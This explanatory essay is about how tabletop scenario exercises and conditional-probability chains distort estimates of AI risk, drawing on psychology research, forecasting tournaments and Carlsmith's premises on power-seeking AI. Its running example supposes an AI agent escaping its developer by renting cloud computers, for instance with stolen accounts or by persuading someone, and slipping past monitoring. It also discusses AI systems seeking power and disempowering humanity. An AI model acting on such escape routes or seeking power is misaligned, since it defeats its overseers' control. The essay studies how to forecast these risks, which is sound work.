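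To check whether imagining an outcome has inflated the players' estimates, an organiser could ask half of them for the probability of failure and the other half for the probability of success. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, they add up to 1.2, so at least one is too high. Dividing both by 1.2 would reduce the failure estimate to about 0.58, but that assumes both groups overestimated by the same proportion. A total of 1 would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that either estimate is right.

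### When the effect grows, disappears or reverses

People in an exercise return to the same event repeatedly. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested the effect of such repetition. Thirty students listed people, places and objects from their own lives, which the researchers combined at random. The students then had 12.5 seconds to imagine each of 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters that might happen within five years, based on these combinations. The next day they imagined half of the encounters four times and the rest once, and rated how plausible each one was.

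De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, applied a similar method to past events. Participants recalled events from their lives and imagined them turning out better, worse or just differently. In one example, a person who had missed a film because a friend's credit card didn't work imagined that the card had worked. The table gives average plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

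| Imagined event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Future, pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Future, unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past, better than what happened | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past, worse than what happened | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past, neutral change | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Repeatedly imagining emotional future events made them seem more plausible. The small rise for neutral events was not statistically significant. Plausibility rose most for unpleasant events, which seemed about as plausible as neutral ones after four repetitions. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in emotional arousal, detail and ease of imagining, and the link was strongest for arousal. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found that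 repetition raised plausibility, from an average of 2.60 to 2.93.

When people repeatedly imagined alternatives to past events, the alternatives seemed less plausible, even though they became easier to imagine and more detailed. Ease of imagining therefore can't fully explain how repetition affects plausibility. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an imagined past with what really happened and notice more differences each time. People can't make this comparison for future events because there is no actual outcome yet. An organiser might use the comparison by basing a premise on a real incident that ended harmlessly and asking players what would have had to be different. It is unknown whether this would work for an incident the players didn't live through.

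The effect also depends on what people already believe. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) describes two experiments in which people imagined events in the coming month three times each. In the first, 32 people chose some events that fitted their plans and some that didn't. Repetition didn't change their belief that either kind would happen. In the second, 69 people imagined some events they thought were certain to happen and some they were unsure about. Belief rose only for the uncertain events, where the odds of a higher rating were 75 percent greater by the third time.

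This suggests that an exercise will affect players least if they have firm opinions, whether they consider an escape absurd or inevitable, and most if they don't know what to think. But firm knowledge may not always protect people. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly read statements they knew to be false, such as "The earth is a perfect square", came to judge them slightly less false.

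### From the laboratory to an AI exercise

Almost all of these experiments used students or other young adults, who spent seconds or minutes imagining elections, illnesses or events in their own lives. An AI exercise may involve senior officials who spend two hours imagining something that has never happened. Some of these differences may strengthen the effect of imagining an event, and others may weaken it.

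The results for uncertain events suggest that knowledge can limit the effect, but the knowledge that protected people in those experiments was about their own plans. Someone with no bicycle has a good reason to doubt that she will go cycling next week, and she still has that reason after imagining it three times. An expert on cloud computing has no equally direct knowledge of whether an AI agent will escape within three years. Expertise also didn't stop the professional forecasters in Istanbul from giving a detailed story a higher probability than one of its parts.

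When a kind of event is new, other experiences have more room to influence how likely it seems. *Imagining the future* (2025), an economics paper prompted by survey data on Covid-19, models how people form beliefs about risks they have hardly any experience of. In the model, experiences compete for retrieval when a person thinks about an event. Months after an exercise, an official who is asked about an AI escape and has no memory of a real one might think first of the exercise. This is a reason to expect a larger effect than in the laboratory, but it is an inference from the model, and nobody in those experiments took part in an exercise.

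A two-hour exercise gives players more time to add detail and become alarmed, which should strengthen the effect, but also more time to run into obstacles, which could weaken it. Participants in the experiments imagined the event itself, while players spend most of an exercise on the response. If ease of imagining is the main cause, players may therefore exaggerate the chance of a chaotic shutdown more than the chance of an escape. If Koehler is right, accepting the premise should raise P(S) however little time they spend picturing it.

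The size of the effect is the hardest part to apply to scenario exercises, because a rise of half a point on a five-point plausibility scale can't be converted into a change in P(S). Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility partly because they feared that likelihood ratings for such novel events would cluster at the bottom of the scale. An organiser who asks players to rate an escape's likelihood from 1 to 5 could have the same problem, since players might give a 1 to both a 2 percent chance and an 8 percent chance. The organiser could detect a change from 2 to 8 percent by asking instead how many of 1,000 possible futures would include an escape.

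The experiments therefore give good reason to expect undecided players' estimates to drift upward somewhat, especially in a frightening exercise, but they don't justify any specific correction. If an organiser subtracted 6 points from everyone's estimate to undo the drift in the running example, the size of that correction would also be a guess.

### What a designer can do

Explaining a different outcome is the best-tested remedy. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, and asked whether people who take risks make better firefighters. The information favored no particular answer. Before answering, some students explained why risk-takers might do better, some why they might do worse, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did arithmetic.

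On a scale from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (they do much better), the control group averaged 8.24. Explaining only why risk-takers might do better raised the average to 10.12, and explaining only why they might do worse lowered it to 5.87. The groups that explained two possibilities had averages between 8.24 and 8.93, which did not differ significantly from the control group's. A second explanation of why risk-taking might make no difference worked just as well as one for the opposite outcome.

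The students' written reasons help show why. Those who had explained one possibility mentioned an average of 1.29 possible relationships, compared with 1.55 in the control group and 1.58 among those who had explained two. Explaining one possibility seems to have narrowed their thinking, which fits Koehler's account, and explaining a second seems to have widened it again.

An exercise designer can use this by asking players to explain why the event didn't happen. After the final turn, and before anyone estimates P(S), the facilitator could say that three years have passed and no agent has escaped, and ask each player to write down why. One might write that cloud companies began checking customers' identities. Another might write that agents did try to escape but monitoring caught them within minutes, or that running a large model on rented computers proved too expensive. Before estimating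 P(F | S), the players should likewise explain how a shutdown succeeded after an escape.

The explanations have to be believable, because Hirt and Markman found in a later experiment that the remedy depended on how plausible the alternative seemed. An explanation such as "everyone stopped using AI" would probably not help. Players should also explain both outcomes. The students who explained only why risk-takers might do worse were as biased as those who explained only the opposite, so an agency that rehearsed only the reasons an escape might not happen could become complacent.

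Players could instead write both explanations before the exercise begins. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 study in which the psychologist Craig Anderson tried both methods. Explaining both possibilities before seeing any data reduced the bias as much as adding a second explanation afterwards, although people who added the second afterwards still leaned towards the possibility they had explained first. The best order isn't settled, since order made no difference in Hirt and Markman's experiment. In an exercise, writing privately at the start has the practical advantage of not reopening the debate about plausibility that the premise was meant to avoid.

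None of this guarantees an accurate estimate. In the firefighter experiment, the remedy returned people to the opinion of those who had explained nothing, which could also be wrong. Koriat and colleagues also found that their students' predictions stayed inflated despite attempts to make them consider other outcomes. Facts can help where they exist. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports on research in which pairing imagined consequences with facts improved people's perception of pandemic risk. Nobody has a comparable record of AI escapes, but an organiser could give players related figures, such as how often intruders rent cloud computers with stolen accounts.

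Organisers should also have players write down P(S) before the exercise, because players may not remember their original estimates afterwards. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007), in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, asked students how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in an average week. One group then imagined scenarios, relevant to their own lives, about cutting down. Their average answer fell from 11.1 drinks to 5.4, and they remembered their original answer as 4.9. Students who read similar material without imagining it lowered their answers from 10.0 to 7.0, but remembered their original answer almost exactly, at 10.2. A player whose estimate rises from 2 to 8 percent might likewise believe that it was 8 percent all along.

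The same result is a reason to leave out imagery that the exercise doesn't need. A one-page briefing is enough for players to discuss who has the power to close a cloud account, without watching invented news footage of casualties. An organiser who wants to test how officials decide under stress may need the footage, but should then rely less on the officials' estimates of how likely the event is.

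Litchfield and Fan gave people a case about employees stealing from a burger chain and asked for one explanation or several. Giving several made people more willing to delay acting while they looked for information, but having several good explanations could also make them feel that they didn't need more data. A facilitator can counter that feeling by asking each player for one fact that would help tell their two stories apart, such as how many escape attempts developers' monitoring caught last year, and assigning someone to find it.

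## How experts' probabilities change when they work through several scenarios

The students who explained two possible answers to the firefighter question ended up close to those who had explained none. They answered on a single scale, so any movement towards one answer was a movement away from the other. Working through four or five futures may not balance experts' estimates in the same way, because if they give each future its own probability, all the probabilities can rise together.

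This problem affects scenario planning, in which people write several contrasting stories about the future to broaden their view of what could happen. It can also affect AI exercises, such as when players list the ways an agent could escape, or when an agency works through several premises in a row and then asks how likely each one is.

### Why a list seems more likely than its heading

Koehler, whose review traced the imagination effect to treating a hypothesis as true, later developed a theory of probability judgment with Amos Tversky. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The same person can therefore give one event two different probabilities, depending on how it is described.

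In the running example, a player compares two descriptions, "an AI agent escapes within three years" and "no agent escapes within three years". She gives each an amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to her. Her probability for the first description, A, against the second, B, is A's share of the total:

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If an expert gives 2 units of support to an escape and 98 to no escape, her probability of an escape is 2 ÷ 100, or 2 percent.

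Now suppose that the facilitator unpacks the escape, replacing the general description with a list of specific ways it could happen:

1. The agent rents computers through an account that staff gave it.
2. It uses an account stolen from another customer.
3. It persuades someone to rent the computers for it.
4. It gets the computers in some other way.

The list describes the same event as before, because the fourth item covers everything the first three leave out. But each item brings its own evidence to mind. A player who gave 2 units of support to "an agent escapes" might give the four routes 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. In the theory, the support for a list is the sum of the support for its items, so an escape now has 6 units and a probability of 6 ÷ 104, or 5.8 percent.

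The facilitator could also expand the other description, replacing "no agent escapes" with a list of reasons, such as monitoring that catches every attempt, identity checks at cloud companies and the cost of running a large model. In the table, this list is assumed to raise the support for no escape from 98 to 147.

| Description of an escape | Description of no escape | Calculation | Judged P(S) |
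|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 2 ÷ (2 + 98) | 2.0% |
| Four routes | General | 6 ÷ (6 + 98) | 5.8% |
| General | List of reasons | 2 ÷ (2 + 147) | 1.3% |
| Four routes | List of reasons | 6 ÷ (6 + 147) | 3.9% |

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. People gave a hypothesis a higher probability when the researchers unpacked it, and a lower one when they unpacked its alternative. Unpacking both sides is fairer than unpacking one, but the player's estimate returns to 2 percent only if support for each side grows by the same proportion. In the table, support for an escape triples and support for no escape grows by half, so her estimate still nearly doubles.

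A facilitator could also ask the player for the probability of each escape route separately. If she answers 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 percent, her probabilities add up to 6 percent, although she puts the probability of an escape by any route at only 2 percent. This is subadditivity, in which the probabilities people give to the parts add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

*Support Theory* reports that subadditivity was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which is one more reason for an organiser to ask in how many of 1,000 futures an agent escapes. The effect was also stronger when the evidence was compatible with the hypotheses. A briefing about an agent that is clever, patient and good at deceiving people would fit all four routes, so players might count it in favour of each.

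A player may be right to raise her overall probability of an escape after unpacking if it brought up a real possibility she hadn't considered, such as stolen accounts. The facilitator can check whether she has changed her mind by asking for her overall estimate again after she has judged the routes. If she now says 6 percent, her estimates are consistent, though 6 percent may still be wrong. If she still says 2 percent, she holds two incompatible opinions about the same event, and the number the organiser records will depend on which question came last.

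The theory implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 1, since each is a share of the same total. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in the experiments reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. A facilitator who asks only how likely an escape is and how likely no escape is could therefore still get answers that don't add up to 1.

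### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve experts' forecasts. Consultants had been selling scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine more futures will be less sure of their favourite one. Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

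The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results in an Econlib review. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

Tetlock's explanation is similar to support theory. An expert starts with the vague idea that Canada might break up, then explores more and more specific versions of it. Quebec secedes, the Atlantic provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story is vivid and makes sense, and an expert absorbed in one finds it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

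Scenarios affected some experts more than others. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory and tend to dismiss whatever doesn't fit it, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes are normally the better forecasters, over both short and long periods, but scenarios raised their probabilities more than those of hedgehogs. The effect was also larger for specialists than for well-informed people from other fields, larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed much as they were, and larger when scenarios were more detailed.

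An organiser who wants a good estimate of P(S), the probability of an escape, would probably invite open-minded people who know a lot about AI agents and cloud computing. If Tetlock's results carry over, an exercise would inflate these people's estimates the most. A stubborn sceptic's estimate might not change, but that wouldn't make it a good estimate.

The evidence that scenarios made the experts less accurate is weaker than the evidence that scenarios made them inconsistent. Caplan presents the loss of accuracy as a finding, while LeCompte writes only of "limited evidence" for it. The experiments covered two subjects, and Canada has not broken up, so any method that made experts take change more seriously would have looked bad there. Yet in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about 1 percentage point. If they had accepted it, experts who had raised their estimates for secession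 might have looked far-sighted, although probabilities that added up to 158 percent would still have been wrong.

### Rescaling the numbers

If someone's probabilities for a complete set of separate futures add up to more than 1, the simplest correction is to divide each one by the total. With a total of 1.58, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.30 ÷ 1.58 = 0.19.

The table applies this to an invented expert who judges four futures before and after working through a scenario for each. She is more worried about an escape than the players in the running example are.

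| Situation in three years | Before | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent has escaped, and agents are in wide use | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| An agent escaped, and the authorities shut it down within 48 hours | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| An agent escaped, and the authorities failed to shut it down in time | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Developers withdrew their agents before any escaped | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
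| Total | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

The rescaled numbers add up to 1, but they differ greatly from her original ones. Her probability of an escape, the sum of the second and third rows, was 0.11 before the exercise and is now 0.35. Her probability for the first future has fallen from 0.85 to 0.54, although she never changed her mind about it. Rescaling would have restored her original probabilities only if the scenarios had inflated all four numbers in the same proportion. Tetlock's results suggest that this usually won't happen, because scenarios inflate the probability of change more than that of the status quo.

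Rescaling also preserves the ratio between any two futures. Her P(F | S), the probability that a shutdown fails after an escape, is about 0.45 before the exercise (0.05 ÷ 0.11), after it (0.25 ÷ 0.55) and after rescaling. If the scenarios had made failure seem twice as likely relative to success, rescaling would not correct that error.

The method also works only when the correct total is known. The four futures in the table must add up to 1, but the four routes to an escape must add up to P(S), the number the organiser is trying to find. If a player gives the routes 6 percent altogether and an escape 2 percent, the organiser can't tell from the arithmetic which figure to believe. Dividing by the total also can't add a future that nobody listed or separate two that overlap. For example, "an agent escapes" and "a foreign government steals a model" could both happen in the same year, so if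 the expert had judged them as two futures, a total above 1 might not be an error.

Experts can instead correct the numbers. When Tetlock's experts faced the inconsistency in their probabilities, the hedgehogs tended to return to the ones they had given before the exercise. LeCompte reports that the foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed while working through the scenarios, which is roughly what rescaling does. Neither approach is safe, because returning to the old numbers discards anything the expert learned, and keeping the new proportions preserves any inflation the scenarios caused.

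A facilitator can ask for a reason for each change. The expert in the table raised her probability for an escape from 0.11 to 0.55, and she should be able to name the facts that justify the increase. If her only reason is that several cloud companies rent computers without checking customers' identities, she might settle on 0.15. She would then take the extra 0.04 from the other futures and divide the 0.15 between a successful and a failed shutdown. If she sets the total for an escape first, a persuasive story about one of these two outcomes can raise its probability only by lowering the other's.

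### When inflation corrects an earlier error

In their 2001 research on the Cuban missile crisis, Tetlock and Lebow found a case in which the higher probabilities might be improvements, rather than the errors they have looked like so far. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba but settled the dispute peacefully. The researchers asked experts how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been as the crisis unfolded.

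They also had some experts divide the violent endings into more specific possibilities before judging them. As support theory predicts, these experts thought violence had been more likely than did experts who considered it as a single possibility.

Tetlock and Lebow argued that the higher estimates weren't necessarily worse. People who know how a crisis ended tend to think it was bound to end that way, and they underestimate how likely the alternatives were. Suppose the evidence in October 1962 supported a 20 percent chance of violence. A historian who knows that the crisis ended peacefully might say 5 percent, then raise that to 15 percent after considering several kinds of violent ending separately. Her new estimate is closer to the truth, even though she has learned nothing new. The same method would have made a colleague's estimate worse if he had started at 20 percent and risen to 30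 percent.

Tetlock's book offers some support for the first half of this argument. Experts tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were, and LeCompte describes scenario exercises about the conditions of the time that partly corrected these memories in both hedgehogs and foxes. However, when the experts imagined alternative histories, the sum of their probabilities again rose well above 100 percent, and it rose most for the foxes.

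The argument is harder to apply to the future. A historian knows which outcome she is likely to overrate, because it is the one that happened. An official thinking about an AI escape doesn't know the outcome, and her initial estimate could be too high or too low. Tetlock's forecasters usually gave too much probability to change and to rare events, and specialists did so more than other well-informed people. Raising those probabilities further would have made a typical expert in his study less accurate.

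Some people do start with estimates that are too low. In 2019, British planners assumed that an emerging infection other than influenza would kill about 200 people. They were thinking mainly of one past outbreak. If they had divided "an emerging infection spreads widely" into several specific diseases and routes, they might have given a higher and more accurate estimate of the danger. A scenario exercise suits a group like this, whose members have left out possibilities that someone else can name.

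The same increase can therefore make one player's estimate more accurate and another's less accurate, and the organiser can't tell which from its size. Suppose the best estimate of P(S), given all the available evidence, is 2 percent. An official who moves from 0.1 to 1 percent has got closer to it, while one who moves from 2 to 8 percent has got further away. In a real exercise, nobody knows the best estimate. An organiser who defends a rise as a correction should be able to say what the players had overlooked beforehand, since the rise itself isn't evidence that they had overlooked anything.

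### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, began in 2011. One of the competing teams ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to estimate the probabilities of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Barbara Mellers, who had been the arbiter in the dispute about Linda, led the team's studies, with Tetlock among her co-authors.

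In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters in the tournament's first year to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. The researchers also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw others' forecasts, or worked in teams.

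They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

Forecasters with scenario training were significantly more accurate than those with no training, and forecasters with probability training were significantly more accurate than both groups. The table gives average Brier scores from the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

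| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had little news to go on. It made no difference to these averages in the middle two weeks, and in the last week the teams with scenario training did slightly worse than the untrained teams. Probability training gave better averages than no training in every column. For the second year, the researchers kept the methods that had worked best, so they dropped scenario training and kept probability training.

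This seems to contradict Tetlock's results for Canada, but the training was designed with such errors in mind. It taught people to think of more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and assigning probabilities that add up to more than 1 to a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. That last error is the main known side effect of working through scenarios. Because everyone who was trained received both the teaching and the warnings, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from imagining more futures and how much from keeping the totals at 1.

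The forecasters also learned a method and used it on dozens of questions, whereas players in an exercise spend two hours on one story that somebody else wrote. The Brier score is also a poor test of forecasts about rare events. If the true probability of an escape is 2 percent, someone who says 8 percent will score worse than someone who says 2 percent by an average of only 2 × (0.08 − 0.02)² = 0.0072. Among people working alone in the first week, the difference in score between those with scenario training and those with no training was about four times that. A method could therefore improve a forecaster's average score across ordinary political questions and still quadruple her estimate for an unprecedented disaster.

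Even so, the result is better than most scenario methods can offer. There is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases helps them make decisions, and *Better forecasting* describes the project's training as a rare exception. Intelligence analysts routinely learn techniques such as brainstorming about alternative futures, but Wicke (2019), in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*, points out that researchers haven't tested these techniques enough.

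*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* lists two other common pieces of forecasting advice: considering alternative hypotheses, which some studies suggest improves accuracy, and breaking a problem into parts that are easier to estimate. Both are compatible with support theory, and need not cause the Canadian error, as long as the forecaster checks the parts against the whole. A player who thinks of four routes to an escape can follow both by making the routes' probabilities add up to her P(S). If she instead judges each route by itself and adds up the answers, she may triple her estimate.

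### Giving the two jobs to different people

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probability judgements but do not specify who should make those judgements. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, which describes joint work by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, sets out a five-step method that brings together project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. The method concentrates on the factors that are both most important to a policy and most uncertain, an idea borrowed from the British government's guide to futures work. Forecasts of these factors are also the most useful, because a better estimate could change the decision.

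An agency running an AI exercise could go further and keep the forecasters out of it. The players would work through the scenarios and write down any facts they found. The forecasters would receive those facts and a plain list of possible futures, without the briefings or the story. They would estimate P(S) as a whole, divide it among the routes, and only then see the players' figures.

If the forecasters say 3 percent and the players say 8, the agency can ask the players what they know that the forecasters don't. Perhaps a player from a cloud company has seen agents open accounts under false names and forgot to write it down. The forecasters may well raise their estimate once they hear this. If the players can point only to how convincing the escape seemed during the exercise, the agency has good reason to stay close to 3 percent.

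## Turning conditional judgements into an overall probability

When an agency keeps its forecasters out of the exercise, its estimates come from two groups. The forecasters estimate P(S), the probability of an escape, while the players learn most about P(F | S), the probability that a shutdown fails after an escape. The agency still needs P(F), the overall probability of a failed shutdown, and it can get this badly wrong even if nobody's estimate drifted during the exercise.

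### Collecting and combining the estimates

An organiser can work in four steps:

1. Before the exercise, ask people who will not play for P(S). Give them a one-sentence definition of the event and a deadline.
2. After the exercise, ask the players for P(F | S). Remind them that S is the bare event, "an agent has escaped", and not the particular escape they have just played through.
3. Ask a third group for P(F) directly, before they see the other figures. People who have already given P(S) and P(F | S) could simply multiply them, which would make the check worthless.
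4. Multiply P(S) by P(F | S), compare the result with the direct estimate, and ask both sides to explain any large gap.

Suppose the forecasters put P(S) at 3 percent and the players put P(F | S) at 0.6, which gives a P(F) of 1.8 percent. The third group puts P(F) at 4 percent. The two groups of forecasters can't both be right, because the authorities can fail to shut down an escaped agent only if one escapes, so P(F) can't be higher than P(S). The organiser might discover that the third group was also counting agents that take over their own developer's computers, which the definition of S leaves out. Without those cases, the group lowers its estimate to 2.4 percent. If P(S) is 3 percent, this implies a P(F | S) of 0.8, so the organiser can ask why the group is more pessimistic about a shutdown than the players who tried to carry one out.

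If an outcome can also happen without the premise, multiplying the two numbers isn't enough. Suppose the agency puts the chance of an AI-run cyberattack that cuts off power to a major city at 10 percent if an agent escapes and 1 percent if none does. With P(S) at 3 percent, the total is 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0127, or about 1.3 percent. About three quarters of that comes from futures in which no agent escapes, which participants in an exercise about an escape would never explore.

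Averaging forecasters' numbers before multiplying them can also distort the result. For example, one forecaster trusts companies and the authorities, and gives a 1 percent chance of an escape and a 0.2 chance that shutdown then fails. Another trusts neither and gives 9 percent and 0.8. Multiplying each person's numbers gives 0.2 and 7.2 percent for P(F), which average 3.7 percent. Averaging first gives 0.05 × 0.5, or only 2.5 percent, because it ignores that the forecaster who thinks an escape is more likely also thinks a failed shutdown is more likely. The organiser can avoid this by also asking the forecasters for P(F | S), after they have read what the players found out, and multiplying each person's numbers before averaging.

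### Chains of several steps

Forecasters can divide an event into more than two steps. A forecaster who is more worried about an escape than the players were, but more hopeful about a shutdown, might give these probabilities for the next three years, each on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

1. Developers routinely give agents accounts they can spend money from: 0.8.
2. An agent tries to copy itself onto rented computers: 0.6.
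3. The developer's monitoring fails to stop it: 0.5.
4. The cloud company's checks fail to stop it: 0.4.
5. The authorities fail to shut it down within 48 hours: 0.3.

The first four steps multiply to 9.6 percent, which is her probability of an escape by this route. All five multiply to 2.9 percent.

Small errors compound in a chain like this. If every step should be 0.1 higher, the answer is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 7.6 percent. If every step should be 0.1 lower, it is 0.8 percent. The high answer is nine times the low one, although few people could say with confidence whether a step should be 0.5 or 0.6. The errors are often related, so they may not cancel out. For example, someone who overrates the competence of technology companies will probably set both the third and the fourth step too low.

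The least likely steps deserve the most attention. Adding 0.1 to the probability of the first step raises the overall probability by an eighth, while adding 0.1 to that of the last step raises it by a third. An exercise about the shutdown would therefore improve this forecast more than an equally good study of payment accounts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of conditional judgements in this field is Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that AI systems will seize power and permanently disempower humanity. He released it in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and revised it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do if they gained power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking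 or military strategy.

Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and he collected their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to forecast the premises. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and updated their answers. Carlsmith published their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares these medians with his original figures and those of two reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

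| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
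| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The estimates in the four columns are close on the first premise and far apart on the fifth, which helps the forecasters see which question to argue about. The superforecasters gave the last premise a much lower probability than Carlsmith did, but he was less inclined to defer to them on it because he thought it was largely a question of ethics.

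The last two rows show why an organiser should ask for the overall figure separately. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his six answers, and he had worried that multiplying stages gives too low a number. The superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their medians. That gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because multiplying medians can lose the links between each person's answers, as averaging did for the two forecasters above.

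Carlsmith put little weight on his exact figure. Low inputs gave an overall probability of about 1 percent, and high inputs gave about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10 percent. After seeing the superforecasters' answers, he moved his estimate somewhat toward theirs, but not far.

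These are now historical forecasts. Someone who today considers the first premise certain could replace Carlsmith's 65 percent with 100, which raises the product from 5 to 8 percent. They would also need to reconsider his 40 percent for the third premise, which partly reflected the thought that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. If powerful systems arrive decades early, researchers have much less time, so that estimate should probably rise too.

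Superforecasters have also done poorly at predicting recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how soon AI systems will gain new abilities. It is less directly relevant to the fourth and fifth premises, which are about how people and institutions would respond and where the superforecasters were much more optimistic than Carlsmith.

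### Whether long chains push the answer too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks nobody should estimate probabilities in this way. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50 percent chance. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 percent.

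Yudkowsky identifies three problems:

- People don't change their minds enough when they merely imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If Trump really won stage after stage, observers would conclude that they had misunderstood the election, and would raise their estimates for the remaining stages.
- People leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

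A small calculation shows how serious the first problem can be. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI industry is careless or careful, and nobody knows which. Each of five safeguards has a 0.8 chance of failing in a careless industry and a 0.2 chance in a careful one. Taken alone, each has a 0.5 chance of failing, and multiplying five of these gives 3 percent. The correct probability that all five fail is

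0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.164

or about 16 percent. Once four safeguards have failed, the industry is almost certainly careless, and the fifth has a 0.8 chance of failing. A forecaster who still says 0.5 has not taken in what the first four failures would have taught her.

Silver's forecast is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The market odds reflected months of polls, debates and votes as well as the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Some of the gap between 25 and 74 percent must come from that extra information.

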